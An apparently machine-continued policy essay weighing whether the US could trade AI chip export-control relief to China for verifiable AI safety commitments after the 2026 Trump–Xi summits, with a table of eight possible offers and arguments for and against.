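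By September officials had held their first AI dialogue inside the trade consultations that preceded Xi's visit to Washington, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. Negotiators could therefore have tied AI commitments to trade or chips, but the published results don't link them. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists one item on trade, covering the truce and a $30 billion reciprocal tariff cut, and another on AI. The AI item sets up the incident channel and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. None of the eight items mentions chips.

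The American account was similar, although the White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both governments confirmed the incident channel, but the summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments".

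Xi urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Trump as wanting to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". A US president has little reason to offer concessions for Chinese limits on AI that he doesn't want, especially if China would expect the US to accept the same limits.

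When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). These are statements of principle, and neither account describes a way to check compliance. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

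China has made this kind of promise before without getting chips in return. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. About two weeks later, BIS tightened the chip controls.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the Shenzhen meeting left the chip disputes unresolved. The US rule on remote access took effect the same day. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records Xi's call for cooperation on AI safety but does not mention chips. Chinese officials had been more direct in May 2024, when they complained about American technology restrictions at the first government talks on AI, in Geneva. By late 2026, Beijing may have lost interest in asking for chips whose import it was itself restricting,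 or it may have preferred to raise the controls in private.

Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The short extension of their trade truce pushed technology restrictions into the next round of talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

### Eight possible offers

The table assumes that the three bills pass in the form reported in early December.

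| Offer | What a president can deliver now | What would remain if the bills passed |
|---|---|---|
| H200-class licences | Licences for individual buyers, or looser conditions for all of them | Licences after certifications and a 30-day wait |
| Blackwell-class licences | Licences, if BIS drops its presumption of denial or makes exceptions | Nothing during the ban, except a request to Congress or a promise of later sales |
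| High-bandwidth memory | Looser BIS rules, if manufacturers have memory to sell | Probably the same, except for memory sent to restricted factories |
| Remote access to chips | Suspension of the November 2026 rule | Depends on whether the law orders restrictions or only allows them |
| Servicing of DUV machines | Looser US rules, but the work may need Dutch permission | US licences for work at restricted factories, though Dutch permission may still be needed |
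| EUV machines | US approval only; the Dutch must license the sale | Almost nothing, because the US must keep a presumption of denial and the Dutch must still agree |
| Removal of firms from the Entity List | Removal of most firms; a separate law protects Huawei's listing | The same, but other restrictions on chips and factories would still apply |
| A promise not to tighten | A pause in new BIS rules, which a president can end at any time | A narrower pause, because the law would order some new controls |

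H200 licences are the easiest offer to deliver, but the US has already granted many. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that BIS approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The article describes the licensing arrangement as negotiated by Washington and Beijing, but China made no known AI commitment in return. To get one now, a president would have to offer more chips, better terms or a promise not to revoke existing licences.

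High-bandwidth memory might be worth more to Beijing. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted the US to ease controls on this memory as part of a trade deal. Huawei and other Chinese designers need it for their AI chips, and Chinese factories struggle to make enough of the advanced kinds. The published chip bills mainly cover processors and chipmaking machines, so a president could probably still offer memory if they passed. But selling it would help Huawei replace Nvidia, which would make American processors less useful in later bargaining. The main suppliers are two South Korean companies and one American company, and memory was so scarce in 2026 that they might have little to spare.

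Taking a company off the Entity List normally requires a unanimous vote by officials from several departments, all of whom answer to the president. Huawei is harder to remove because the defence act for 2020 bars the Commerce Department from delisting it until the department certifies to Congress that Huawei has resolved the charges against it and that the US has dealt with the security threats. Delisting other companies would help them buy ordinary American parts and software, but not Blackwell chips, because the licence requirement for those chips covers all of China.

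### A promise not to tighten

A president could promise to add no new controls, which would address a complaint Beijing has made repeatedly since 2025. The promise would require no export licence or congressional vote and would cost American companies nothing.

Trump would find it hard to keep a general promise of restraint. His cabinet was divided over how to respond to chip diversion when he left for Shenzhen, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026). The administration was also considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models, and a senator introduced a bill that week to revoke China's normal trade status, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expected the new chip curbs to test the détente. The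 MATCH Act would make such a promise even less believable, because it could force BIS to add controls.

A president could more easily keep a narrower promise, such as giving China 60 days' notice before any new chip control. But Chinese companies would use the notice to stockpile, and the US could not respond quickly to a newly discovered way of evading the rules.

### Relief that Congress approves in advance

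Congress could pass a law that eases chip controls when China meets stated conditions. For example, the law could require BIS to license up to 100,000 Blackwell-class chips a year, but only as long as inspectors confirmed that China was declaring its largest AI data centres and allowing visits.

China would know the terms before making any concession. For the relief to last, the law would have to require the licences, not just allow them, and suspend BIS's power to impose a new control on the same chips.

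This design would last the longest but be the hardest to enact. Opponents could filibuster it in the Senate, and the Democrats who take control of Congress in January have led the criticism of chip sales. Elizabeth Warren wants tighter limits on AI development, so verified Chinese limits might interest her more than soybean purchases. But Faisal quotes her summarizing the bills as "Don't send chips to China", which leaves little room for a deal. Congress might also write conditions so broad that Beijing would reject them, as Moscow rejected the terms of Jackson–Vanik in 1975.

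The law would also have to specify who decides whether China has complied. A president with that power could overlook violations or deny relief that China had earned, depending on their attitude toward China. An independent panel of inspectors would be fairer, but both governments might reject its judgment on a matter of national security.

### Small steps that the US can reverse

The US could release chips in batches and wait for China to take its own step after each one. Beijing already works this way. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that China would no longer keep its side of a promise all at once and would "do it step by step", AsiaOne reports.

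The 30-day review would slow such an exchange. If there were four batches and the administration notified Congress of each only after China had completed a step, the reviews alone would take 120 days. Sending all four notices at the start would save time, but Congress would have to judge later batches before knowing whether China had kept its word.

The US could not take back the chips it had delivered, and China would have less reason to comply after the last batch arrived. The US would therefore need to keep offering something, such as newer chips or spare parts.

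Renting chips is easier to reverse. Suppose a Chinese company rents 10,000 Blackwell chips in a Malaysian data centre for three months at a time. If China broke its commitment, the US could order the provider to end the company's access that day, and the chips would still be in Malaysia. A president could make this offer now by suspending the November rule for approved customers.

However, the company would keep any model it had already trained, and a few months of access may be enough to train a very capable one. Chinese companies would also know they could lose access mid-project. McCormick's language in the defence bill may rule this option out.

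### Chips at known sites

Location checks could support a deal in which China bought chips for declared data centres and the US stopped deliveries if the chips moved. The checks would give inspectors a starting point for verifying an AI commitment, but would not show what the chips were doing.

If China bought all of the nearly 900,000 H200-strength chips that the January 2026 rule allows, they would make up about two-thirds of its new supply, with its own factories making the rest. If it bought only 100,000, they would make up about 18%. These shares leave out smuggled and rented chips, so the checks would cover an even smaller share of the chips China uses.

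China could keep every American chip at its declared site and still do the prohibited work on Huawei's chips, so a serious agreement would have to cover Chinese-made chips too. Beijing would also have to drop its objection to tracking.

### Joint offers with allies

The US and the Netherlands could jointly allow ASML to service certain machines in China, renewing the permission every six months if China kept an AI commitment. China would need the servicing for years, so the two governments would have something to withhold.

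But output at Chinese factories would not fall until 12 to 18 months after maintenance stopped, so China could break an AI commitment and still use its factories almost normally for a year. While servicing continued, it would also help China make more of its own chips, which would reduce the value of any later American offer.

The US and Dutch governments would also have to agree on when China had broken its promise. A Chinese promise to report AI incidents would not reduce the military risk that the Dutch controls address, and the MATCH Act would discourage lenient Dutch licensing. Adding Japan to the offer would be even harder while China is penalising Japanese exports.

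### Trades outside chips

A president could offer tariff cuts or investment approvals, instead of chips, in return for AI commitments. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls and could help build trust. China also has other concessions to make. According to the White House fact sheet on the 2025 truce, China agreed to end its retaliation against American chipmakers, which benefited the US chip industry without requiring AI chip sales.

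The US already wants other things from these trades. It wants farm purchases and rare earths in return for lower tariffs, and in November 2026 China was still behind on most of its farm pledges apart from soybeans. An American negotiator who also asked for AI commitments would probably have to accept less of something else. Congress could interfere with these trades too, for instance by revoking China's normal trade status.

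The two countries could instead exchange commitments on AI. Each could promise to warn the other about a dangerous model, or to let outside experts test its most capable systems for particular risks. The 2026 summits produced much weaker agreements of this kind. The three bills would not restrict such an exchange, but the US would have to accept limits or disclosures of its own, which Trump resisted in September.

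### Is it worth trading chips for AI commitments?

In 2024, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe proposed a framework called Chips for Peace. The US and its allies would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits more widely, and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. The same logic would let a country earn access to chips by accepting safety rules, though O'Keefe did not propose a specific sale to China. In January 2025, the technology executive Alvin Graylin and the analyst Paul Triolo called for a broader change of policy, arguing that neither the US nor China could win an AI arms race and that the two should cooperate.

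The best argument for an exchange is that some AI dangers would reach the US wherever they began. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a system that could attack computer networks, American companies could be among the victims. It might then be reasonable to trade a few thousand older chips for inspections that made such an accident less likely.

The US would be wise to make concessions only in return for acts it can observe. Inspectors can count chips at a declared data centre, and they might be able to confirm that a laboratory had tested a model before release. They could not easily confirm that a Chinese commander made every military decision that AI had influenced. A channel for reporting AI incidents has a similar weakness, because a government that hides an accident looks the same as one that has had none.

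Many American politicians and officials reject any such trade. When Chinese officials asked Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, to ease export controls in August 2023, she refused, saying "we don't negotiate on matters of national security". Schumer and Warren also object to negotiating over chip controls. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that well-enforced controls were essential to keeping China from obtaining millions of chips. On this view, the chips would strengthen China immediately, while its promises might prove worthless. A larger American lead could also give developers there more time to make their systems safe.

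The argument about time depends on developers using that time well, because a lead does little for safety if American companies race each other just as fast. Refusing on principle to bargain over controls also has a practical problem, because the US has already relaxed controls in return for revenue and minerals. Opponents of all chip sales can consistently object to those decisions too. But if a president is going to relax a control anyway, asking for a verifiable AI commitment would be better than asking for nothing.

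Regular trades could encourage China to create new dangers, or exaggerate existing ones, to win US concessions for removing them. The US might also have an incentive to impose controls just to trade them away, as it seems to have done with chip-design software in 2025. Both governments could reduce this risk by making concessions in return for lasting arrangements, such as inspections, rather than the withdrawal of a recent threat.

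### Does China want the chips enough to pay?

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in December 2025 that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted to make its own. Much of what happened in 2026 supports him. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. Even if all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would have been a sixth of the stock in Hong Kong.

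Yet Chinese companies want computing power. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Although Beijing was restricting imports, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Large-scale smuggling is also evidence of demand, since buyers accept legal risks to get the chips.

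Chinese AI companies need chips now, but the Chinese government worries that buying them would leave the country dependent on a supplier that can cut it off. The government decides what China concedes in negotiations, so strong demand from Alibaba or DeepSeek does not guarantee that China would concede much for chips. Beijing could still be willing to make concessions for memory or servicing, which would help Chinese factories make their own chips. Dan Wang of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, counted the easing of the "technology embargo" among China's gains from the 2026 summits, according to AsiaOne.

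Beijing might value Blackwell chips more than the H200, because Chinese companies would find them harder to replace. The US has not offered them, so nobody outside the Chinese government knows what Beijing would concede in return. The stock in Hong Kong suggests that another large batch of H200 licences would win very few concessions.
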